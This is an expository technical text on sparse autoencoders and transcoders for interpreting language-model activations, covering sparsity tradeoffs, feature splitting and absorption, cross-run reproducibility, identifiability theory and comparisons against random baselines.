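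Some transcoder latents correspond to single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for latents whose encoder and decoder weights both closely matched those of one neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In late layers of Gemma 3 models, these latents made up between 5.9% and 37.1% of the total, depending on the model's size, but accounted for 57.9–82.8% of all latent activations. Early layers had very few of them.

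This differs sharply from what Nanda found in his one-layer model, and it fits the view that many neurons in larger models are readable as they are. But the match isn't exact. In one layer, the latents typically fired about a third as often as their neurons, so they seem to miss many of the neurons' activations. Transcoders also represent things that single neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for the best latent and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most activated the latent contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons.

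### Activations from outside the neurons

When an SAE takes MLP neuron activations as its input, as in Bricken and colleagues' experiment with 512 neurons, each latent is a weighted sum of those activations followed by a threshold. Many later SAEs instead take the MLP layer's output, which is the sum of every neuron's output weights multiplied by its activation. Each latent still computes a weighted sum of neuron activations before the threshold, but the output usually has fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons (128 versus 512 in Bricken and colleagues' model), so different patterns of neuron activity can produce the same output. For instance, if two neurons have identical output weights, the SAE receives the same input whether both are active at strength 1 or only one is active at strength 2.

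The most studied SAEs take the middle layers of the residual stream as input. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both train SAEs on the residual stream, the first exclusively. The stream contains the original token's vector and the outputs of every attention and MLP layer so far, so only part of a latent's value is a weighted sum of MLP neurons. If a latent's value is 5, for example, the token's vector might have contributed 1, attention layers 2.5, and MLP neurons from several layers the remaining 1.5.

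A residual-stream latent is therefore not strictly a combination of neurons, and its decoder column describes a change to the stream rather than to any neuron's output. We can still calculate a neuron's direct contribution to the latent's reading by multiplying the neuron's activation by the dot product of its output weights and the latent's encoder row, if no normalisation step comes between the neuron and the encoder.

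## How do the number of directions, the sparsity and the random start change the result?

Whoever trains an SAE chooses how many latents it has and roughly how many can be active at once, and training starts from random weights. All three affect which directions the SAE finds, and therefore how it splits a neuron, even though none is a property of the network being studied.

### Fewer active latents

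Using fewer latents makes an activation vector easier to explain but leaves more of it out. Suppose an input contains three features at right angles, with strengths of 3, 2 and 1. The squared length of its vector is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. One latent can rebuild 9/14 of this, or 64%. Two can rebuild 93%, and three can rebuild all of it. The gain from each extra latent shrinks as L0, the average number of active latents, grows.

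*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of this tradeoff. The table shows four ReLU SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, trained on Qwen3-8B with different L1 penalties. It gives loss recovered instead of explained variance. Loss recovered is 100% if the model predicts text as well from the rebuilt activations as from the originals, and 0% if it does as badly as with the activations set to zero. The description score measures how well a written description of a latent predicts which new passages activate it.

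| L0 | Loss recovered | Description score |
|---|---|---|
| 788 | 98.9% | 0.82 |
| 361 | 98.6% | 0.84 |
| 216 | 98.4% | 0.85 |
| 112 | 97.7% | 0.87 |

Cutting the number of active latents from 788 to 112 made the latents somewhat easier to describe but roughly doubled the unrecovered loss, from 1.1% to 2.3%. Explained variance is usually lower than loss recovered. It was about 0.85 for the trained SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026).

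The type of SAE also matters. On the same model, a BatchTopK SAE with 87 active latents recovered 98.9% of the loss, as much as the ReLU SAE did with 788.

### When L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features actually present per input, and that SAEs with a different L0 learn the wrong directions. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice between readability and accuracy.

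One experiment used artificial activations with 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions. The features' activity was correlated, and 11 were active at a time on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures of features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

The SAE with an L0 of 5 nevertheless rebuilt the activations better than one made by hand from the true features and held to the same L0. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88. A small example shows how this can happen. Let a cat be (1, 0) and a sofa (0, 1), and allow one active latent per picture. The errors are the squared distances between the original and rebuilt vectors, with no biases:

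| Picture | Error with sofa latent at (0, 1) | Error with sofa latent at (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat alone | 0 | 0 |
| Sofa alone | 0 | 0.36 |
| Cat and sofa | 1 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1 | 0.40 |

The cat latent stays at (1, 0) in both columns. Tilting the sofa latent towards the cat makes it slightly less accurate for a sofa alone but much more accurate for the two together, so the mixture lowers the training loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that when two features rarely occur together, a latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other. In a language model, for example, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

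This makes plots of reconstruction error against L0 a poor way to choose between SAEs, because at a low L0 the mixed SAE would look better than the correct one. Gradually raising L0 to the correct value during training didn't fully fix the directions. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong directions, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the features.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of it. Mixed latents share components, so their decoder directions should overlap more. In the artificial data, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Detecting known concepts from a few latents also worked best near that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

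This is reasonable evidence that a very low L0 does harm, but it doesn't determine the correct L0 exactly, since the overlap in one Gemma layer was almost flat over a wide range of L0. There may also be no single correct L0 for a whole SAE. In another Gemma layer, some latents seemed to become cleaner at an L0 of 750 while others seemed to become more mixed.

### What a larger dictionary adds

The latents' directions are together called the SAE's dictionary, and adding latents makes it larger. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 Small's residual stream. Here are four of them:

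| Latents | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The largest SAE has 128 times as many latents as the smallest and less than half the error, although returns diminish. The extra latents could either capture things that the smaller SAE missed or divide what it already had into finer pieces. To find out which, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. A latent that lowers the error adds information, while one that raises it mostly repeats what the smaller SAE already represents.

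Latents tended to reduce the error if their decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE, so the researchers used this threshold to sort the rest. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these unmatched latents responds to "make sure", and its nearest matches have a similarity of only about 0.3. When it is active, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's.

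The other 57% had at least one close match. Some are nearly unchanged copies, and others come from feature splitting, in which one latent in a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found that a latent for base64 text split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. So at most 57% of the latents in the larger SAE came from splitting, at this threshold and for this pair of sizes.

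Splitting can be useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a latent for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But a larger SAE may also produce a latent that detects the word "bank" in any context. As when images are clustered using a distance threshold, you can't tell from the number of parts how many unrelated meanings there were.

### Latents made of other latents

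Some latents in larger SAEs closely match several latents in a smaller one, so they look like combinations. Training can favour combinations over their components because they are sparser. For example, six latents are enough to describe pictures of shapes in three colours and three forms, but each picture then needs two active latents, such as "blue" and "square". With nine latents, an SAE can have one for every combination, such as "blue square", and each picture needs only one active latent.

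Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt 49,152 directions from 2,304 new ones, using about four for each. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five from descriptions of its parts in 73% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

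The parts also resembled the latents of a smaller SAE trained directly on the network's activations. This supports the idea that many latents in large SAEs are combinations, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Choosing four parts per latent also sets L0, which carries the same risks as any other choice of L0.

If SAEs found the network's basic units, they would find all of them, and none would divide further. The small SAEs miss some units, and the large ones often contain units that can be divided. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size suits every purpose. Their study covers only two language models and no very large SAEs, and it leaves open whether another method could find basic units.

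### Absorption and hedging

Sparsity can also make a general latent fail to activate on some inputs that have its feature. Suppose an SAE represents "starts with S" by (1, 0) and the word "short" by (0, 1). The token "short" has both features, so its vector is (1, 1), and rebuilding it takes two active latents. If the latent for "short" instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild the vector by itself. The "starts with S" latent can then stay inactive on "short", even though the word starts with S.

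This is called absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. The general latent becomes an unreliable detector, and people who look only at the inputs that activate it won't notice the cases it misses.

Ghosh and colleagues measured absorption with a standard benchmark, which estimates how much of a concept other latents capture in place of its main latent. In the four ReLU SAEs from the first table, average absorption rose from 41% at an L0 of 788 to 61% at an L0 of 112. Absorption was much lower in other types of SAE on the same model. At an L0 of about 87, it was 17% with JumpReLU, 12% with BatchTopK and 3% with Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to limit it.

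An SAE with too few latents has the opposite problem, known as hedging. Suppose it has only one latent for the three pictures of cats and sofas. Pointing the latent at the cat gives a total error of 2. Pointing it halfway between the two, at (0.71, 0.71), gives a total error of 1, with 0 for the picture of both and 0.5 for each of the others. The SAE therefore has a lower error with a latent for "cat or sofa", although the network represents them separately.

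Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the mixing caused by a low L0 as a form of hedging. This mixing affected every latent in their artificial example with an L0 of 5. Language models have no comparable count, because counting mixtures requires knowing the true features. Researchers therefore have no safe SAE size to choose. Adding latents should reduce hedging, but it also gives the SAE more room to split features and combine them.

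### Different random starts

Two SAEs with the same size, L0 and training data can still find different directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights.

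Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

By this rule, 42% of the latents were shared. Only 30% were shared in SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. More latents and a higher L0 both reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs.

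The latents that didn't recur had lower description scores on average, but some scored very well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest latent in the other SAE was unrelated, so anyone who trained only that SAE would have missed it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. This doesn't contradict the 42%, because their rule for matching latents requires only a similar decoder direction and their SAEs had 16,384 latents. The distribution is more informative than the average, since many latents appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

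The unstable latents activated less than half as often as the stable ones, and more of them responded to word fragments. Removing them also changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity. Someone interested in a rare feature may still need an unstable latent.

### More training data

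Ghosh and colleagues tested whether an SAE's directions settle down as it sees more data. They trained four types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, using 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens. They then compared the SAEs trained on less data with the 500-million-token version, using Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. The table shows the share of latents that matched for two of the types:

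| Model and SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

The SAEs' usefulness levelled off much earlier. One BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B recovered 98.4% of the loss after 5 million training tokens and 98.9% after 500 million, but the two versions have very few directions in common. Some measures got worse with more data. Absorption, for example, rose from 3% to 12% between the same two versions.

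The matching rule is strict, and the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens still had some relation to the reference. In the Gemma BatchTopK SAE, 67% of latents had the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings, although most of these pairs were not very similar. Even when the two pairings agree, the matched latents may have little in common. In one weakly aligned pair, the first latent responded to the word "average" and the second to mathematical formatting.

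The SAEs being compared may have started from the same random weights, which would probably make the matching figures higher than they would be for independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights.

Training SAEs on activations selected to be as different from each other as possible gave higher description scores than random selection in 79% of comparisons, but the SAEs recovered less of the loss. This selection favours unusually long activation vectors, so the resulting SAE describes a different mix of inputs.

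### What disagreement between runs means

One explanation is that there is no true set of directions to find. Paulo and Belrose lean towards this view and regard an SAE as one useful way to divide up activation space. This is mathematically possible because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, several different sparse combinations can produce the same activation vector when directions overlap strongly.

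Another explanation is that the true set is larger than any one SAE, so each run finds a different part of it. This fits the finding that many unshared latents are interpretable, but it also implies that every latent should eventually recur as runs are added. Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs and found that about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each other run, only about 1% would be missing from all of the other eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some latents must therefore be much less likely to recur than others, as in the 96 runs on GPT-2.

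Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the unstable latents are different axes for the same region of activation space. For example, one run might find the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another finds (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Weighted sums of either set can produce every vector in the space. But the highest cosine similarity between directions from different sets is 0.67, so none count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

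In support of this, they found that a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. The unstable directions spread over about 59–65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, but two regions of that size would still overlap considerably by chance. The result suggests that different runs divide some shared region differently, but it doesn't show that the region contains a small number of many-sided concepts.

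Training may also stop at poor solutions. An SAE's loss has many local minima, and the random start affects which one training reaches. This explanation is supported by the increase in overlap with longer training and by a test with planted features, in which Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four SAE types recovered fewer than 10% of the features. Better training would help in this case, but not when L0 is too low, because the mixed directions then have a lower loss than the true ones.

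These explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on increasing amounts of data will converge on the same directions if, among other conditions, the best solution is unique and training reaches it. When two runs find different directions, we can't tell from that alone which condition failed.

Runs can agree with each other and still be wrong, because the training objective can reward the same mistake in every run. On Qwen3-8B, the ReLU SAEs were more reproducible than the BatchTopK SAEs at every amount of data, but they had far more absorption at a similar L0.

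### Making the directions more stable

Archetypal SAEs, introduced by Fel and others in 2025, tie each latent's direction to typical points computed from the data, called archetypes. This limits how much the random start can affect the result. The restriction can't improve the best possible reconstruction error for a given size and L0, because an unrestricted SAE could learn the same directions. It may make the error worse if some of the network's features point in directions that the restriction excludes.

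Another remedy is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE of the original size from the directions that recurred most often. After brief further training, its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE, while an SAE built from the least recurrent directions did much worse. The main drawback is therefore the need to train several SAEs, rather than poorer reconstruction. However, further training moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction even though other runs don't find them.

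Researchers can also change the network so that its activations have a more definite decomposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work that trains a language model together with its SAE while keeping the decoder directions nearly at right angles to each other. With so little overlap, each activation vector has only one sparse description, and the SAE can recover it more reliably. But these are directions in the retrained model, and the original model may not have used them.

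## Do the methods find true features or only plausible ones?

Two SAE runs can both find the same direction even if it isn't a true feature. We need to know when only one set of directions is correct before asking whether SAEs find it.

### When only one answer fits

Suppose we know every feature's direction, and an activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of at most m of these directions. If a different combination of at most m directions gave the same vector, subtracting one combination from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2m directions that equals zero. The combination is therefore unique if every set of 2m directions is linearly independent. Mathematicians call the size of the smallest dependent set the spark, so the condition is that the spark exceeds 2m, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains.

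In the triangle of cat, car and dog, any two directions are independent, but all three add up to zero, so the spark is 3. The condition holds for pictures with one feature but not two. For example, a cat and a car, each of strength 1, give the same vector as a dog of strength −1. A ReLU removes this ambiguity because it doesn't allow negative strengths.

Nobody can calculate the spark of a large dictionary, because there are far too many sets of directions to check. The answer is also unique if μ(2m − 1) < 1, where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. This condition is easier to check but stricter. With m = 20 active features, every overlap must be below 1/39, or about 0.026. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so they fail this condition. But any 100 of them are almost certainly independent, so their spark is 101 and the answer is still unique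 for up to 50 active features.

Real activations never fit exactly, so it also matters whether another short combination comes close. The restricted isometry property excludes this. It requires

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

for every short list of strengths z, where D contains the directions and δ is small. Suppose two directions overlap by 0.98, and z gives them strengths of 1 and −1. Then |z|² is 2 but |Dz|² is only 0.04, so swapping one feature for the other hardly changes the activation vector, and a little noise would hide which was present.

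An SAE also has to learn the directions, which requires varied inputs. If cats and sofas always appeared together, an SAE could determine the plane containing both directions from the activation vectors, but not the directions themselves. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two SAEs will learn nearly the same directions, and activate them on the same inputs, if both have low reconstruction error, their latents occur in varied combinations, and those combinations roughly satisfy the inequality above.

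This theorem is about agreement between SAEs. It would extend to the network's own features only if those features met the same conditions, which we can't check without knowing the features. Nelson and colleagues also prove that, with some dictionaries, two SAEs can learn the same directions and rebuild the activations equally well but activate different latents for the same input.

### How training can miss it

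Even when a unique answer exists, training may not reach it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a cat is (1, 0), a sofa is (0, 1), and the two never appear together. An SAE with two latents could represent them perfectly. But suppose the first latent responds equally to both and adds (0.5, 0.5) to the reconstruction, while the second never activates. The error is then 0.5 for each picture, or 1 in total. No adjustment to the first latent can lower this total, and the second gets no training signal because it never activates. Training stops with one mixed latent and one dead one. This helps explain why it is useful to reset dead latents, as Bricken and colleagues did.

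An SAE can also have zero error without finding any feature. Suppose it has three latents with directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and uses the same directions to read the input and rebuild it. A cat, at (1, 0), activates the first two latents at 0.71 each, which rebuilds the input exactly. A sofa, at (0, 1), activates the first and third, which also rebuilds the input exactly. None of the latents points along a feature. The true solution needs only one active latent per picture, so a limit of one active latent would exclude the false solution, but a limit of two would allow both. In artificial data with four known features, Tang and colleagues found that training produced solutions of this kind, with almost no error but no latent aligned with a feature.

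Another obstacle is the encoder, which calculates all the latents' activations in a single step. To test its effect, Nelson and colleagues built artificial activations from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, trained SAEs that allowed negative activations, and compared pairs of runs. Of the latents that were active in either run for a given input, 49% were active in both. The figure rose to 91% when a slower search algorithm chose the active latents using the same learned directions, and to 99.7% with an encoder that refined its answer over five steps.

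On real activations from Pythia-160M, though, the five-step encoder lowered the reconstruction error, but its runs agreed with each other less than the ordinary encoder's did. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the more complex encoder is harder to train.

### Planting features in artificial data

Korznikov and colleagues planted known features and measured directly how well SAEs recovered them. Earlier tests of this kind typically had about twice as many features as dimensions, but SAEs for language models often have at least 32 times as many latents as dimensions, so the researchers planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active per input, with strengths of around 1. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the planted features, so neither setting could explain a failure.

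In one version, all the features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to about 6 in 100.

| SAE type | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, varying frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the equal-frequency version, the three unsuccessful types still explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features, so the other types failed because of how they were trained. Korznikov and colleagues think a strict limit on every input allows fewer false solutions.

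When frequencies varied, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered around five times as many features as the others, so explained variance is a poor guide to recovery.

However, the 7–9% counts every feature equally, and the SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones. Given the range of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. These SAEs captured much more of the typical input than the raw count suggests, but they probably missed any given rare feature.

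The test may also be harder than finding features in real activations. With 20 active features and typical overlaps of 0.1, interference changes a latent's reading by about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45. Even with the correct directions, roughly 40 of the 3,180 absent features would have readings above 1 by chance and so appear present. If its features were also random directions of strength 1, a layer with 2,304 dimensions and 160 active features out of 73,728 would have about 5 such false readings.

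Independent planted features lack the correlations we would expect in a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used real activations, whose true features are unknown, to compare fully trained SAEs with SAEs that had a random part. A frozen-decoder SAE reconstructs activations from fixed random directions. A frozen-encoder SAE has fixed random encoder weights, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. In a soft-frozen SAE, training can change the decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

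The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The probing score is how accurately one or five latents detect a known concept, such as a language or a sentiment, where guessing would score about 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers copy some latent activations from one word to another. For example, they might try to change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while keeping its answer for the language people speak there as French. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay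 the same.

The trained SAE scored 0.90 for interpretability, as measured by description scores. The paper's summary gives 0.87 for the best random version. The closest figure in the main text is 0.88, for the soft-frozen SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results by comparing random baselines with trained SAEs, giving 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen SAE, while the one for probing comes from the frozen decoder. No single random baseline came close to the trained SAE on all three measures.

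The gaps also look larger when measured from the lowest meaningful scores. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 on the intended fact and 1 on the others, so it averages 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than doing nothing, while the trained SAE scored 0.72. In a later Gemma layer and in a Llama model, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so we can learn very little from similar scores there. Across all the tables, trained SAEs were significantly better than the random versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

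### How random a soft-frozen direction is

The soft-frozen SAE seems to provide the strongest evidence against trained SAEs, because its directions stay close to their random starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ that a given feature lies within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions. So a latent can't point exactly along a feature, but it can still point partly towards one.

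Suppose a latent starts at a random direction w, and a true feature t is at right angles to w, with both of length 1. The direction 0.8w + 0.6t also has length 1. Its similarity is 0.8 with w and 0.6 with t, so the rule allows the latent to move there. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only 1/√2304, or about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore be almost 30 times as similar to a feature as a random direction typically is.

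Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The second column below shows how close a latent can get to a feature at right angles to its start, which follows from the same calculation. The last row is the frozen decoder with directions drawn uniformly at random, as in the soft-frozen SAEs. (The frozen decoder in the previous table started from directions matched to the spread of real activations, so even those were not fully independent of the data.)

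| Required similarity with the start | Possible similarity with a feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Editing performance and explained variance fall as the directions are allowed to move less, and the drop is by far the largest when they can't move at all. Even small movements evidently help, so the soft-frozen SAE is not a purely random control. Its results are consistent with each latent learning part of a feature.

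Single-latent probing results barely change, but this may be because they depend on when latents activate, which the encoder determines. The same is true of interpretability. Training adjusts the encoder freely in both the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen SAEs, so the frozen-encoder SAE is a better control for these two measures. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE's average score was 0.90.

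The frozen encoder does support a narrower criticism, that a good probing score is weak evidence that an SAE has learned a feature for the concept being probed. Its best single latent detects concepts with 64% accuracy, although its encoder weights are untrained. With tens of thousands of random latents, at least one will match almost any given concept fairly well.

The scores may also be too imprecise to separate good SAEs from bad ones. The probing and editing tests come from SAEBench, a widely used set of benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ran SAEBench's tests on SAEs at many points during training and found that some scores fell as training continued. If a test can't reliably distinguish an early SAE from a finished one, it is less surprising that random and trained SAEs score similarly.

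A more demanding check is whether latents stay inactive when they should. *SAE-Audit* (2026) scored each direction on passages written for a different direction's name. Random directions and neurons still scored 36–66% because they were active on almost any text, while SAE latents scored 2–4%. The SAE latents were clearly more selective, though the random directions, unlike the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen SAEs, had no trained encoder.

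### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Another test for learned features removes the learning from the network instead of from the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent. A judge model then used the description to decide whether marked tokens in passages activated the latent.

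In many settings, the random networks scored close to the trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave the trained models fresh random noise for each token. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the judge was not simply accepting any description.

Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the sparse structure was already in the input. Every occurrence of a token starts with the same vector, even in most of the random networks, and most tokens are rare. Random layers can preserve this structure. If the input x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum with the same strengths along new directions. An SAE may find those directions, and a latent that responds only to the word "bank" is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about banks.

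This calculation leaves out the network's nonlinear steps. In small experiments, random networks with these steps seemed to make their inputs even sparser. Heap and colleagues don't claim to know which effect matters more in the transformers.

Latents from trained and random networks did differ in a way that the description scores missed. Latents from random networks usually activated on one token or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, later layers had more latents that responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if those latents represent more abstract properties. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between the two in their one-layer transformer. In models trained on chess, earlier work found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than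 from random ones.

A comment on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the method of generating and scoring descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues later obtained high description scores from a random GPT-2 as well, so the scores did not distinguish it from the trained model. Recurrence across runs did, because many of the trained model's latents recurred and the random model's did not.

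### Using decoys to limit false discoveries

Researchers often look for latents related to a particular concept. If they tested 32,768 latents at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 1,600 would seem related by chance even if none were. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, which are decoy variables that resemble the real ones.

The study used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M. Each latent got a decoy designed to have the same correlations with the other latents, but generated without using the labels. Enkhbayar then trained a classifier on all the latents and decoys together and compared their weights:

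W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its decoy|

If a latent has no connection with sentiment beyond what the other latents provide, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The method picks the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

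The method selected 129 latents, with a threshold of 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 latents could have had a W of −0.158 or below. If the method's assumptions hold, at most 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries on average, or about 13 of the 129.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry real information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a latent for French text or dates could be a true feature and still be useless for judging film reviews. The method can also miss latents that are weakly connected to sentiment.

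Selection also doesn't show that a latent is a true feature. A random direction could be selected if it happened to correlate with sentiment, so testing random directions too would be useful. The guarantee also depends on realistic decoys. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas SAE latents are often exactly zero and never negative. A latent could beat its decoy because of this difference in shape, but Enkhbayar didn't test how much that matters.

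### Features that need more than one direction

All these tests assume that a true feature is a single direction. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) report counterexamples in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shape the activations formed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. A position on a circle needs two coordinates, which aren't separate features because each limits the values the other can take.

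If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, projecting each day onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. An SAE could have one latent per day and use thresholds to remove the projections from neighbouring days. Every latent would then have an accurate label, but the labels would not show the order of the days, which the network also represents.

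The directions also fail the conditions for a unique answer. Adding 0.8 times Tuesday's vector to 0.8 times Thursday's gives Wednesday's vector, so we can't distinguish Wednesday from a mixture of Tuesday and Thursday from the circle alone. Sparsity favours Wednesday because it needs only one latent.

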